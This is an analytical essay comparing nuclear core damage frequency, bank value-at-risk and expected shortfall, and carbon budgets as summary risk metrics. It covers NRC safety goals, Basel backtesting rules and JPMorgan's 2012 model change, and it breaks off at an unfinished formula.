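The NRC adopted safety goals in 1986, after the presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended them. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported the principle behind them, that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

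Neither goal mentions the core, and testing a plant against them directly would take a Level 3 assessment, so the NRC uses two simpler benchmarks instead. These are a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a large early release of radioactivity no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years (NRC, 1997). CDF was thus a means of checking the health goals, though the agency's advisory committee wanted to make it a fundamental goal (NRC, 1998).

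The goals don't bind plant owners directly. Travers (2001), then the NRC's executive director for operations, notes in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the 1986 policy was not a regulation. The policy did influence how the agency decides whether to make existing plants add safety equipment.

CDF has more effect on decisions about changes. A plant owner who wants to test a pump less often, for example, can calculate how much the CDF would rise. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC issued in 1998, sets out which increases it will consider. Since 2000 the agency has also given inspection findings a colour, which for many problems at a reactor depends on how much the problem raised the CDF. The two schemes use similar steps:

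| Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Owner's request for a change | Colour of an inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considered | Green |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considered if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 | White |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Not normally considered | Yellow |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Not normally considered | Red |

In the plant with two generators, if one is broken, the other is the only protection, and the CDF rises from 1.1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. The colour depends on how long the fault lasted, because the increase in CDF is averaged over a year. A fault of eight hours would be green, a day white, a week yellow and a whole year red. A worse colour brings more inspections, so CDF serves here as a trigger. A real plant would have other safeguards, so the increases would be smaller.

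The guide's limits are only as reliable as the calculations that plant owners supply. The NRC uses a separate guide, first issued in 2004, to judge whether a plant's PRA is good enough for the decision in question. The owner must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and several layers of protection, whatever the PRA result.

The world has more than 400 reactors, so a small risk at each one adds up. If 400 reactors each had a CDF at the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year, they would have 0.04 core damage accidents a year between them, or one every 25 years on average. Under international guidelines, new plants should achieve 1 in 100,000, which would mean one accident every 250 years on average for the same number of reactors.

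The NRC has recently given PRA a larger role, while the role of CDF has become less certain. Its Part 53 rule, an optional route to a licence that took effect on 29 April 2026, covers designs that might not use ordinary water as a coolant (NRC, 2026). In some of these designs the fuel is already liquid, so the concept of damage to a solid core does not apply. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that PRA supplements the other requirements under the older rules but is central under Part 53, where it helps determine which equipment counts as safety equipment and how the plant plans for emergencies. Applicants propose their own comprehensive risk metrics and targets. This may suit unusual reactors, but a regulator will find it harder to compare two plants if their applicants have chosen different measures.

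Existing plants are still under the older rules. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed adding more risk-informed alternatives to those rules, and that its chairman hoped to have a final version ready for review around the end of the year.

### Near misses as evidence

Plants have many more near misses than accidents. A precursor is an event that would have damaged the core if something else had also gone wrong. For each precursor, analysts in the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program set the PRA model to match the plant's condition that day, including any broken equipment. They then calculate the probability that the event would have led to core damage, called the conditional core damage probability.

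In the earlier example, if outside power fails while one generator is under repair, only the other generator can prevent core damage, and the conditional probability of core damage is 1 in 100. With both generators available, it is about 1 in 1,000. Even if neither event causes harm, the first is about ten times as serious.

Fukushima Daini, about 10 km south of Daiichi, was a real case of this kind. The 2011 tsunami also flooded it, but one external power line survived, and skilled operators kept all four reactors cooled. The international severity scale for nuclear events, which runs from 0 to 7, represents such cases badly. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, point out that an event that had a more than 10% chance of becoming a level 7 disaster can score at most 3 if luck prevents the disaster.

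Adding up the conditional probabilities of all the precursors in a fleet and dividing by its reactor-years gives an estimate of the CDF. Suppose 100 plants like the one in the example run for a year. About ten of them lose outside power, each with a conditional probability of core damage of about 1 in 1,000. The sum is 0.01, and dividing by 100 reactor-years gives 1 in 10,000, the same as the original calculation. But this estimate uses the number of power cuts that really happened, and analysts can recalculate it each year to show a trend.

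The method is difficult to apply to actual accidents. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a conditional probability of core damage of 1 because the core was damaged. Wheatley and colleagues object that the valve could have closed and prevented the accident, so treating the damage as certain exaggerates the CDF.

### What assessments leave out

A PRA covers only the accidents its analysts have thought of. Rasmussen's team conceded that it couldn't prove its list was complete, but thought a missing accident was unlikely to change the overall risk significantly. But according to Wheatley and colleagues, 30% of the significant precursors at American plants between 2000 and 2010 were events that the NRC's models did not capture, even though the models were mature and the plants had been running for decades. The share of risk that the models missed could be higher or lower than 30%, because the missing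 events could have been more or less dangerous than the others.

Early assessments also had a narrow scope. The main analysis in the 1975 study covered only faults inside a plant running at full power. In March of that year, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Rasmussen's team added an estimate for such a fire in an appendix, and full methods for analyzing fires came later. The restriction to full power also mattered, because about a quarter of the incidents in the events database with some relevance to core damage happened while the reactor was shut down, starting up or powering down.

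External events are especially difficult to handle because they can cause an emergency and disable the safeguards at the same time. At Fukushima Daiichi, emergency power was available after the earthquake until the tsunami arrived. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, note that the site lost 12 of its 13 emergency diesel generators. Multiplying 12 separate failure probabilities, as if the failures were independent, would have put the probability of that loss close to zero.

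Three reactors melted, and a figure per reactor-year doesn't show whether accidents happen one at a time or together. Suppose a site has three reactors, each with a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per year. If their accidents are unrelated, one reactor will melt about every 3,300 years on average. If only a giant wave can damage them, and it always damages all three, there will be a triple meltdown every 10,000 years on average. Each reactor's CDF is the same in both cases, but the emergency services would need very different plans. Part 53 asks applicants to consider how reactors on the same site affect one another.

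Two teams can also get very different results for similar plants. Lochbaum compared Wolf Creek in Kansas with Callaway in Missouri, which were built to the same standard design. Some events were supposedly 10 to 20 times more likely to lead to core damage at Callaway. In Tennessee, the owner of two similar plants, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident, then recalculated and found it twice as likely.

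Lochbaum also objected that the assessments assumed plants met every safety requirement and had no design errors, although owners reported more than a thousand violations a year and hundreds of design errors. When he wrote in 2000, the NRC had no minimum standard for the calculations. It has one now, but Wheatley and colleagues still found in 2018 that results for different plants could vary by a factor of 100, partly because of real differences in equipment and natural hazards and partly because of differences in method.

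### The independence assumption

Wortman, Kee and Kannan have a more basic objection to the arithmetic. In its simplest form, CDF is the rate of initiating events multiplied by the fraction of time that the safeguards are out of action. This is correct only if events arrive independently of the state of the safeguards. If the safeguards tend to be down at the times when events are most likely, the product is too low. The full relationship, with each term averaged over a long period, is:

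CDF = (event rate × safeguard unavailability) + covariance of the two

The covariance measures how much the event rate and the unavailability rise and fall together. It is zero if they are unrelated, and the simple calculation leaves it out.

The missing term can be large. A hypothetical coastal plant spends 1% of its time in severe storms. In calm weather, dangerous events occur at a rate of 0.05 a year and the safeguards are unavailable 0.5% of the time. During storms, events occur at a rate of 5 a year and the safeguards are unavailable half the time. The long-run averages are about 0.1 events a year and 1% unavailability, which multiply to 1 in 1,000 a year. But the storms alone contribute 0.01 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.025 a year, so the true figure is about 1 in 40. Multiplying the averages gives a result about 25 times too low, even though both averages are accurate.

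Wortman and colleagues argue that the covariance can never be negative, because an initiating event doesn't make broken equipment start working. They conclude that the simple calculation always gives a figure that is either correct or too low. They also conclude that nobody can work out the size of the error from plant records, because nobody can directly observe the changing likelihood of an event.

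The word "always" seems too strong. Operators can postpone maintenance when a storm is forecast, which makes the safeguards more available than usual when they are likely to be needed. The covariance would then be negative even though no event had repaired anything. Analysts can also treat dangerous conditions separately. The Leibstadt assessment has 26 initiating events for earthquakes alone, and an analyst can give the safeguards a different chance of failure in each. In the coastal example, separate calculations for calm and stormy weather would give the right answer, but they would require good data on how the safeguards perform in severe storms, and a plant may have very little.

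Wortman and colleagues also doubt that a CDF always exists. They define it as the average number of core damage accidents per year over an unlimited time, which requires conditions to stabilize eventually. But the climate is changing, and engineers keep finding and fixing faults. No real reactor would suffer a long series of meltdowns, either. This is a good argument against treating CDF as a strict frequency. It is weaker if CDF expresses analysts' current beliefs, which is how Kaplan and Garrick understand probability.

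### Calculated rates and experience

Calculated core damage frequencies can be compared with the accident record. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 3,000. If every reactor had met the stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000, there would have been an 86% chance of no accidents. Even at the benchmark of 1 in 10,000, the expected number would have been only one or two.

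Five accidents are too few for a precise estimate, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The count is also open to dispute. Treating Fukushima as one accident would reduce it to three, and some people would exclude Chernobyl because its design was unlike that of Western reactors. More importantly, the average includes decades when plants were less safe than they are now.

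Precursors give a larger sample, so Wheatley and colleagues can examine shorter periods. They find that the American rate fell by about two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island, when the NRC required extensive changes. The NRC itself had estimated a rate of 2.3 in 1,000 for the 1970s. Wheatley and colleagues estimate about 6 in 100,000 from 1980 onwards, which is within the 1 in 10,000 benchmark and similar to current PRA estimates. For northern and western Europe and Canada combined, they estimate about 1 in 10,000 over the region's whole nuclear history.

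The precursor estimate is the best evidence that modern CDFs are roughly right, but it isn't fully independent of them because its conditional probabilities come largely from the same PRA models. If a model underestimates common-cause failures, the precursor estimate will too. Outside the United States, Wheatley and colleagues had to infer the probabilities from severity scores, which they call very imprecise. They also warn that their method may not capture rare accidents beyond what plants were designed for. In Japan, South Korea and India, the events connected with Fukushima, which a 2010 precursor study could not have included, raise the estimate from about 1.4 to 13.5 in 10,000.

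Many practitioners answer that the absolute figure is not the main point. Wheatley and colleagues see PRA's main value in relative figures, which help engineers compare designs and find weak points. In the example with two generators, common-cause failures account for more than 90% of the CDF, so the owner should spend money making the generators less alike. That advice would hold even if outside power failed three times as often as the analyst thought, because the error would multiply the frequency of every path by the same factor.

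The 1975 study identified the loss of all mains and generator power as an important route to a meltdown, but the NRC didn't issue a rule about it until 1988. Robert Bernero, an NRC official quoted by Lochbaum, said in 1983 that the industry had been so concerned with using PRA to meet safety goals that it neglected using PRA to manage risk, a use that had anticipated an accident like Three Mile Island.

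Rankings can still be wrong. An analyst who has left out flooding will not rank flood barriers, and may recommend adding a second generator in the same basement as the first. Rankings can also be wrong if the storm problem affects one accident path but not another, because the error then doesn't cancel out.

Some decisions depend on the absolute CDF. To compare nuclear power with other sources of electricity, Wheatley and colleagues assume a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which they consider cautious for a Western plant, and an average cost to society of \$100 billion per accident. That comes to \$10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than the corresponding cost of fossil fuels. With a CDF of 1 in 1,000, the cost would be about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and nuclear power would probably compare unfavorably.

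## Value-at-risk in bank supervision

A bank learns every evening how much its traders made or lost that day, whereas a nuclear plant may never have a core damage accident. Value-at-risk (VaR) summarises the risk of trading losses in one figure. If a bank has a one-day VaR of \$100 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than \$100 million on about one trading day in 100, but the figure doesn't show how much more.

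JPMorgan helped to spread value-at-risk (VaR) by publishing its own version of the method in 1994. In 1996, international supervisors let banks use VaR to work out how much capital they needed. In 2012, JPMorgan halved one unit's VaR by changing the model while the unit was over its limit.

### Estimating VaR

Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, give the standard definition. For a loss L and a confidence level α, such as 0.99:

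- VaR at level α = the smallest amount ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α

In words, it is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding.

Many banks estimate value-at-risk (VaR) by historical simulation. The bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of the last 250 trading days, about a year, and ranks the results. The 99% VaR is the third-largest loss, because 248 of the 250 results (99.2%) are no worse than that, while only 247 (98.8%) are no worse than the fourth-largest.

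Another method assumes that gains and losses follow a bell curve, so that the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations. A bank can defensibly estimate the standard deviation from the past year or from a longer record that includes a crisis. Suppose a \$1 billion portfolio had a daily standard deviation of 0.8% over the past year and 1.5% over the longer record. The VaR of the same portfolio would be about \$19 million using the past year and \$35 million using the longer record.

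If VaR is calculated from one year of data, a very bad day counts fully for 250 trading days and then drops out. VaR can then fall sharply even though neither the market nor the portfolio has changed.

JPMorgan used yet another method. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the bank looked at 264 trading days and averaged the losses on the worst 33. On a bell curve, this average of the worst eighth is about 1.65 standard deviations from the mean, which is almost exactly the cut-off for the 95% VaR. The bank acknowledged in its annual report that the method assumes past price changes are a fair guide to the immediate future.

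### The 1996 rules and backtesting

A bank's capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders are hurt. The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees common standards for its members to put into law. In 1996 it amended its capital rules so that banks could use their own VaR models to calculate the capital required for trading risks. The models had to estimate the 99% VaR over ten days. The required capital was the previous day's VaR or, if larger, the average VaR over the last 60 days times a multiplier of at least 3. A bank with an average VaR of \$100 million therefore needed at least \$300 million of capital for its trading risks.

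This gives the bank a reason to produce a low VaR. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) was meant to counter that by comparing each bank's forecasts with its results. The comparison uses one-day VaR, because over ten days the traders would have changed the portfolio, and a year has only 25 separate ten-day periods. An accurate 99% VaR should be exceeded on 1% of days, or about 2.5 times in 250. Each such day is an exception, and the number of exceptions sets the multiplier:

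| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

The zone boundaries are based on how likely an accurate model is to produce a given number of exceptions. If the model is accurate and days are independent, the bank has an 89% chance of four exceptions or fewer, and only about 3 chances in 10,000 of ten or more. Ten exceptions are therefore strong evidence against the model, while five could be bad luck. *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, from the rulebook of the Saudi central bank (SAMA), repeats the Basel Committee's explanation that a middle zone is needed because no single threshold would clear nearly all accurate models and also catch all the relevant inaccurate ones.

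Small understatements of VaR are hard to catch. If losses follow a bell curve, a bank that reports a VaR 10% below the true figure should have about 4.5 exceptions a year instead of 2.5, and it has a slightly better than even chance of staying in the green zone. A bank that reports half its true VaR would have about 30 exceptions, which is deep in the red zone. But if its true VaR were \$100 million, the formula would require only 4 × \$50 million, or \$200 million, while an honest bank would need 3 × \$100 million, or \$300 million. The multiplier alone doesn't make cheating unprofitable, so the system relies on supervisors being willing to reject a bad model.

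### Two loans

A bank has two loans whose outcomes are independent. Each has a 4% chance of losing 100 and a 96% chance of losing nothing, so its 95% VaR is 0. The chance that neither loan fails is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%. This is less than 95%, so the 95% VaR of the pair is 100, even though the VaRs of the separate loans add up to 0.

This makes VaR awkward for dividing a bank's risk limit among its trading desks. If management allowed each desk a 95% VaR of zero, every desk could hold one of these loans, and the bank would have a risk that no desk had reported. This doesn't happen if losses follow bell curves, because the VaR of a combined portfolio is then never more than the sum of its parts' VaRs. Even for these loans, the problem disappears at the 99% level, where the VaR is 100 for each loan and also 100 for the pair. The cut-off therefore determines whether spreading money over two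 loans seems to add risk or reduce it.

The example also shows that VaR ignores the size of losses beyond the cut-off. If each loan could lose a million instead of 100, its 95% VaR would still be 0. A trader with a VaR limit can therefore risk a rare but enormous loss, for instance by selling insurance against unlikely events, and still report a very low VaR.

Expected shortfall (ES) deals with both problems by averaging the losses in the worst cases. At the 95% level it is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. For one loan, those outcomes consist of the 4% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of losing nothing:

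- One loan: (4% × 100 + 1% × 0) ÷ 5% = 80
- Both loans: (0.16% × 200 + 4.84% × 100) ÷ 5% = 103.2

The pair's ES of 103.2 is well below 160, the sum of the two loans' separate ES figures, as it should be when the loans are unlikely to fail together. If the desks' ES limits add up to the bank's limit, the bank stays within its limit whenever every desk does. If the possible loss on a loan rises to a million, its ES rises to 800,000.

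### Scoring the forecasts

Expected shortfall also has a drawback, which is that no scoring rule for it on its own ensures that forecasters get the lowest average penalty by reporting the true value. VaR has such a rule. Suppose two teams forecast a bank's 99% VaR every day for a year, and management wants to know which team did better. Management can charge each team 99 cents for each dollar by which the loss exceeds its forecast, and 1 cent for each dollar by which the forecast exceeds the loss. If a team with the right forecast raises it by a dollar, it pays an extra cent on 99 days in 100 and saves 99 cents on the other day, so on average it gains nothing.

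Statisticians call a measure elicitable if it has a scoring rule like this. Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011 that ES is not elicitable, and *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) extended the result to a wider family of measures that average over the worst outcomes.

An example using ES at the 50% level, which is the average of the worst half of outcomes, shows why. Portfolio A always loses 10, so its ES is 10. Portfolio B has a one-in-four chance of losing 20 and otherwise loses nothing. The worst half of its outcomes is an equal mix of 20 and 0, so its ES is also 10. Now suppose a hidden coin toss decides which portfolio the bank holds. If a scoring rule makes 10 the best forecast for both A and B, it also makes 10 the best forecast for the coin toss, because the expected penalty for any forecast is the average of its expected penalties for A and B. But the worst half of the combined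 outcomes is a one-eighth chance of losing 20 and a three-eighths chance of losing 10, which gives an ES of 12.5. So no scoring rule can make the correct ES the best forecast in all three cases.

The problem is less serious than it first appeared. Emmer and colleagues point out that a bank can check ES in two steps, first the VaR and then the average loss beyond it. In 2015, Tobias Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting showed that a single rule can score the two forecasts together, so a supervisor can rank competing models if banks report VaR alongside ES. Ziegel notes that tests of a single model's ES also exist, although they can't rank models.

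A single extreme day also affects the two measures differently. With 250 days of data, ES at the 97.5% level is the average loss over the worst 6.25 days. If the worst loss were \$200 million instead of \$50 million, the ES would rise by \$24 million, while the 99% VaR, the third-largest loss, would stay the same. Some statisticians criticize ES for this sensitivity, because one odd observation can change the result. Emmer and colleagues reply that in finance and insurance, very large losses are facts and not measurement errors. That seems right for a measure meant to warn of large losses.

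Ziegel identified another family of measures, expectiles, whose forecasts can be scored on their own and under which combining portfolios never increases a bank's total measured risk. An expectile is the loss at which the average excess above it and the average shortfall below it are in a fixed ratio. Few managers would find that easy to use, and Emmer and colleagues saw too little evidence in favour of expectiles to replace ES with them.

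### The 2007–08 crisis

In early 2007, a bank that estimated VaR from the previous few years was using data from a calm period. If the standard deviation of its daily results then doubled, losses would exceed an unchanged 99% VaR on about 12 days in 100 instead of one. If it tripled, losses would exceed the VaR on about 22. In August 2007, David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's finance chief, said that the firm had seen price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. On a bell curve, even a move of eight standard deviations should happen less than once in the history of the universe. The sensible conclusion is that the estimated standard deviations or the bell curve were wrong.

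Jon Danielsson and colleagues warned in 2001 that VaR rules could make crises worse. A VaR model treats prices as unaffected by the bank's own trades. This is reasonable for one small bank, but not when all banks have to cut their risk at the same time.

For example, a bank with \$1 billion in shares and a daily standard deviation of 1% has a VaR of \$23 million, just within a limit of \$25 million. If the standard deviation doubles, its VaR becomes \$47 million and it has to sell almost half its shares to comply. Selling is a sensible way for each bank to manage its own risk, but if fifty banks sell together, they push prices down and increase the danger to all of them. The banks all estimate VaR from past prices, so the falls raise their VaR again and they have to sell more. In calm markets the process runs in reverse, because a falling VaR leaves every bank room to buy.

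It is hard to tell how much of the 2007–08 fall in prices came from VaR limits, because many institutions also had to sell when they lost their short-term funding. The Basel Committee responded to the crisis with an interim package, Basel 2.5. It added a stressed VaR, which banks estimate from a period of turmoil, and separate charges for risks that ordinary VaR had largely missed, such as a borrower defaulting. One addition, the comprehensive risk measure, played a part in the JPMorgan case.

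### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) managed about \$350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office kept most of the money in safe bonds, but its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives. These contracts resemble insurance against companies failing to pay their debts, and the bank said they offset its lending risks. In 2012 the portfolio lost at least \$6.2 billion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected nearly 90,000 documents to find out why.

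In December 2011, the bank told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total that determines how much capital a bank needs. Banks usually do this by selling risky positions. The manager in charge of the portfolio instead sent Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, a plan to cut the total by \$13 billion, including \$7 billion from changing the models.

On 16 January 2012, the CIO exceeded its VaR limit of \$95 million, which also pushed the whole bank over its limit of \$125 million for four days. Risk managers told the bank's leaders that a new model would soon cut the CIO's VaR by 44%. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary limit of \$140 million for the bank. On 30 January the bank approved the new model and applied it from 27 January. For that day, the CIO's VaR was \$132 million under the old model and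 \$66 million under the new one.

The CIO's limit stayed at \$95 million, despite a recommendation to lower it to \$70 million to suit the new model. When the subcommittee asked why, Drew answered that "everything can't happen at once". The traders now had room to buy, and the portfolio's net size, measured by the amount of insurance cover, grew from \$51 billion at the end of 2011 to \$157 billion by the end of March. The CIO did not exceed its VaR limit again while the new model was in use. On 6 April, that model gave a VaR of \$68 million, while the old one would have given \$192 million, about twice the limit.

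The traders had an argument for changing the model. Patrick Hagan, the CIO analyst who designed the new one, told the subcommittee that losses had not exceeded the old model's 95% VaR on any day in the previous year, when the bank should have expected losses that large on 12 or 13 days. If the old model had been accurate and the days independent, the chance of this would have been about 3 in a million. The old model therefore probably overstated the risk in 2011. But the portfolio was about to triple in size, so a year without such losses was a poor guide to its future risk.

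The new model also had errors. Hagan had never designed a VaR model before, and he ran this one by entering data into spreadsheets by hand. A calculation error probably halved the volatility the model used. The bank's reviewers had noticed some of the operational problems and asked for a plan to fix them, but they approved the model before the plan was carried out. Banks normally run an old and a new model side by side for several months and study the differences, but JPMorgan's reviewers didn't compare the two sets of results. The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received copies of emails about the change and asked no questions. In May the bank went back to the old model.

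The CIO had limits or warning levels on five risk measures, including VaR, and breached them more than 330 times between January and April 2012. Managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014) identify one exception in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*. On 23 March, Drew learned that the portfolio had passed a limit on what it would lose if the price of credit insurance rose by 10%, and she stopped the trading at once. Most of the damage came later, because the bank needed the rest of the year to get rid of the positions, and other investors who knew what it held traded against it.

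The clearest warning was the comprehensive risk measure, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year in badly stressed markets. For this portfolio, it rose from about \$2 billion on 4 January to \$6.3 billion on 22 February. The CIO's chief market risk officer wrote that the figures "look like garbage" (he later said he meant unreliable). The bank's modelling staff replied that a \$33 billion increase in the portfolio explained the rise.

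The estimate was very close to the eventual loss, partly by coincidence. The traders bought far more after 22 February, and the subcommittee describes credit markets that year as relatively benign, whereas the measure assumes severe stress. The warning that the portfolio could lose billions was correct, and it was enough reason to stop, but it did not accurately predict how the loss would happen.

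Hagan also looked for a way to lower the result without changing the formulas. The comprehensive risk measure applied to some positions and a different measure to others, so he proposed dividing positions between the two groups in whichever way gave the bank the lowest capital requirement. A colleague phoned to tell him not to put such things in emails. The bank eventually let him choose the initial split, provided that each position then stayed in its group. A bank can therefore meet a limit on a modelled quantity by selling positions, changing the model or reclassifying what goes into it, but only selling positions necessarily reduces the risk.

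### The case for VaR

JPMorgan's 2011 annual report described VaR as a consistent measure for comparing risks across its businesses. This is useful because a billion dollars of government bonds may be less risky than \$50 million of options, so managers who looked only at the size of positions could rank them wrongly. VaR expresses both risks as potential losses in dollars. It also lets a bank set limits for desks that trade different things, although those limits don't simply add up to a limit for the whole bank.

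Even the JPMorgan case offers some support for VaR as a trigger for action. The chief executive learned of the January breach within days, before most of the losses, but managers replaced the model. Under the old model, the CIO would have been over its limit continuously from mid-January, and the whole bank would have exceeded its own limit in each month from February to May. The subcommittee concluded that the bank could have limited, and perhaps prevented, the losses by ordering the CIO back under its limit in January.

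Backtesting lets outsiders settle arguments about a model without understanding its mathematics, because they only have to count how often losses exceeded the forecast. The same test works across countries. Like the Basel Committee's rules, Bahrain's rulebook, in *CA-9.6 Backtesting*, sorts banks into green, yellow and red zones by how many times losses exceeded a one-day 99% VaR over 250 days.

The test depends on traders reporting their profits and losses accurately, because losses they hide cannot appear as exceptions. By 16 March 2012, JPMorgan's London traders had reported losses of \$161 million for the year, but valuing their positions at the usual midpoint prices would have shown losses of \$593 million.

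Backtesting also works only for fairly common losses. A one-day 99% VaR should produce a few exceptions every year, enough for supervisors to check it against experience, but the losses that destroy a bank are much rarer. The American rules that took effect in 2013 set the comprehensive risk measure at the 99.9% level over a year. Losses should exceed an accurate model's estimate at that level about once in 1,000 years, which is too rare to backtest. Hagan called it "madness" to trust a model at such extremes. He had an interest in saying so, because the measure was making his office look bad, but he was right that no record of results could confirm the model's estimates there.

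### The move to expected shortfall

In January 2016, the Basel Committee adopted new rules for trading risk that replace the 99% VaR with expected shortfall (ES) at the 97.5% level. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are nearly equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the change matters most for portfolios where extreme losses are more likely than that distribution implies. The committee revised the rules in 2019.

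Supervisors still use VaR to check banks' models. The Basel Committee's current standards use ES to set capital but also require each trading desk to pass backtests, which *Internal models approach* bases on VaR. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, in a year. Each measure is used for the purpose it suits best, but a bank can pass these tests and still be wrong about how large its worst losses will be.

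Ten years after the committee adopted the rules, several large jurisdictions have yet to apply them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) describes the delays. Canada and Japan have introduced the rules. The UK expects to apply the part covering banks' own models from 2028. The United States published a new proposal on 19 March 2026 for a 90-day consultation. The proposal has no starting date and departs from the Basel text. The EU has postponed its own version twice, to January 2027, because it feared its banks would be at a disadvantage.

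On 4 June 2026, the European Commission adopted temporary changes instead of a further delay, which EU law no longer allowed. According to its *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the changes will apply for three years from 1 January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. Both have three months to object, and this period can be extended by three more.

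One of the changes affects a test of whether a model's daily results match the profits and losses that the bank's traders see. Under the Basel rules, a trading desk that fails must use a standard formula set by regulators. Until the end of 2029, EU supervisors will only monitor the results. The European Commission says this is because desks have failed the test even when their models were not necessarily at fault.

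Another change lets banks whose capital requirements would rise under the new rules apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. Each bank has its own multiplier, recalculated every three months. A European bank could therefore adopt the new measure of risk in 2027 and hold about as much capital against its trading as the old rules required.

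## What the three metrics depend on

An ideal summary risk metric would meet six conditions. Everyone would agree on the event or limit it refers to, and something measurable today would have a stable relation to the harm. Smaller, more frequent events would provide data about the catastrophe. The quantity would add up across actors, so a regime could divide it among them. Measuring the hazard would not change it, and later outcomes would show whether the estimates had been right. None of the three metrics meets all six conditions.

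| Condition | Remaining carbon budget | Core damage frequency (CDF) | Value-at-risk (VaR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed end event or limit | Yes: limits in the Paris Agreement | Yes, except for reactors with liquid fuel | Partly: banks agree on the loss level, but such a loss is not a bank failure |
| Stable relation between something measurable and the harm | Yes, roughly: warming per tonne of CO2 | Partly: depends on a complete list of accidents | Only in calm markets |
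| Data from smaller, more frequent events | Yes: the warming so far | Yes: equipment failures and near misses | Yes, but mostly on ordinary losses |
| Can be added up or divided | Yes, though states disagree about shares | Can be added up, but nobody divides a total | Not reliably |
| Hazard unaffected by measurement | Yes for CO2, but the allowance for other gases depends on policy | Mostly | No |
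| Check against later outcomes | Slow | Weak: very few accidents | Yes for ordinary losses, no for extreme ones |

The carbon budget comes closest, because measuring CO2 doesn't change how much heat it traps. Warming is also gradual, so the 1.24 °C so far is evidence about the next few tenths of a degree. The main weakness is that errors take a long time to show. A year of emissions adds about 0.02 °C, while natural variability moved the global temperature by 0.13 °C between 2024 and 2025. The corrections are also large. Better aerosol models alone cut the budget for 1.5 °C by about 100 Gt, more than two years of global emissions.

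### Frequent events and rare ones

Engineers have good records of how often valves and generators fail, but there have been too few accidents to check the accident rates they calculate from those records. In 1969 a consultant warned the US Atomic Energy Commission that a reactor might fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. In the debate that followed, the agency's staff wrote down an informal goal of one in a million a year for a major accident, and one in ten million for any single type. Thomas Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, calls such goals unverifiable. At one in ten million per reactor per year, 1,000 reactors would have an accident of a given type once every 10,000 years on average.

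Banks get new results every day, but these provide little evidence about crashes. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets* tested JPMorgan's published method on the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index from 1996 to 2000. The method, which assumes a bell curve, worked well at the 95% confidence level, which helped it become a standard, but it underestimated the risk at higher confidence levels. Such a model will still produce a figure for a once-in-a-thousand-years loss. VoxEU's *when risk models hallucinate* compares this to a chatbot making up an answer, since the model's data contain no such event.

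Even the frequent losses are hard to forecast. In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, Jon Danielsson (2001) tested several standard models on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities over the 1990s. With one common type of model based on the bell curve, losses exceeded the 99% VaR between about a third and more than twice as often as they should have, depending on the asset and how much past data the model used. Danielsson could measure this error by counting the losses, but nobody can do that for a reactor accident expected once in 10,000 years.

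### Hazards that respond

Danielsson's more basic objection is that a risk forecast, unlike a weather forecast, changes what it predicts, because traders respond to it and market risk consists largely of what traders do. Of the three metrics, VaR has the best data but measures the least stable hazard, and both are true because people trade every day.

The usual VaR limit shows how the response works. *Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries* (2026) writes it as:

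k × σ × x ≤ R

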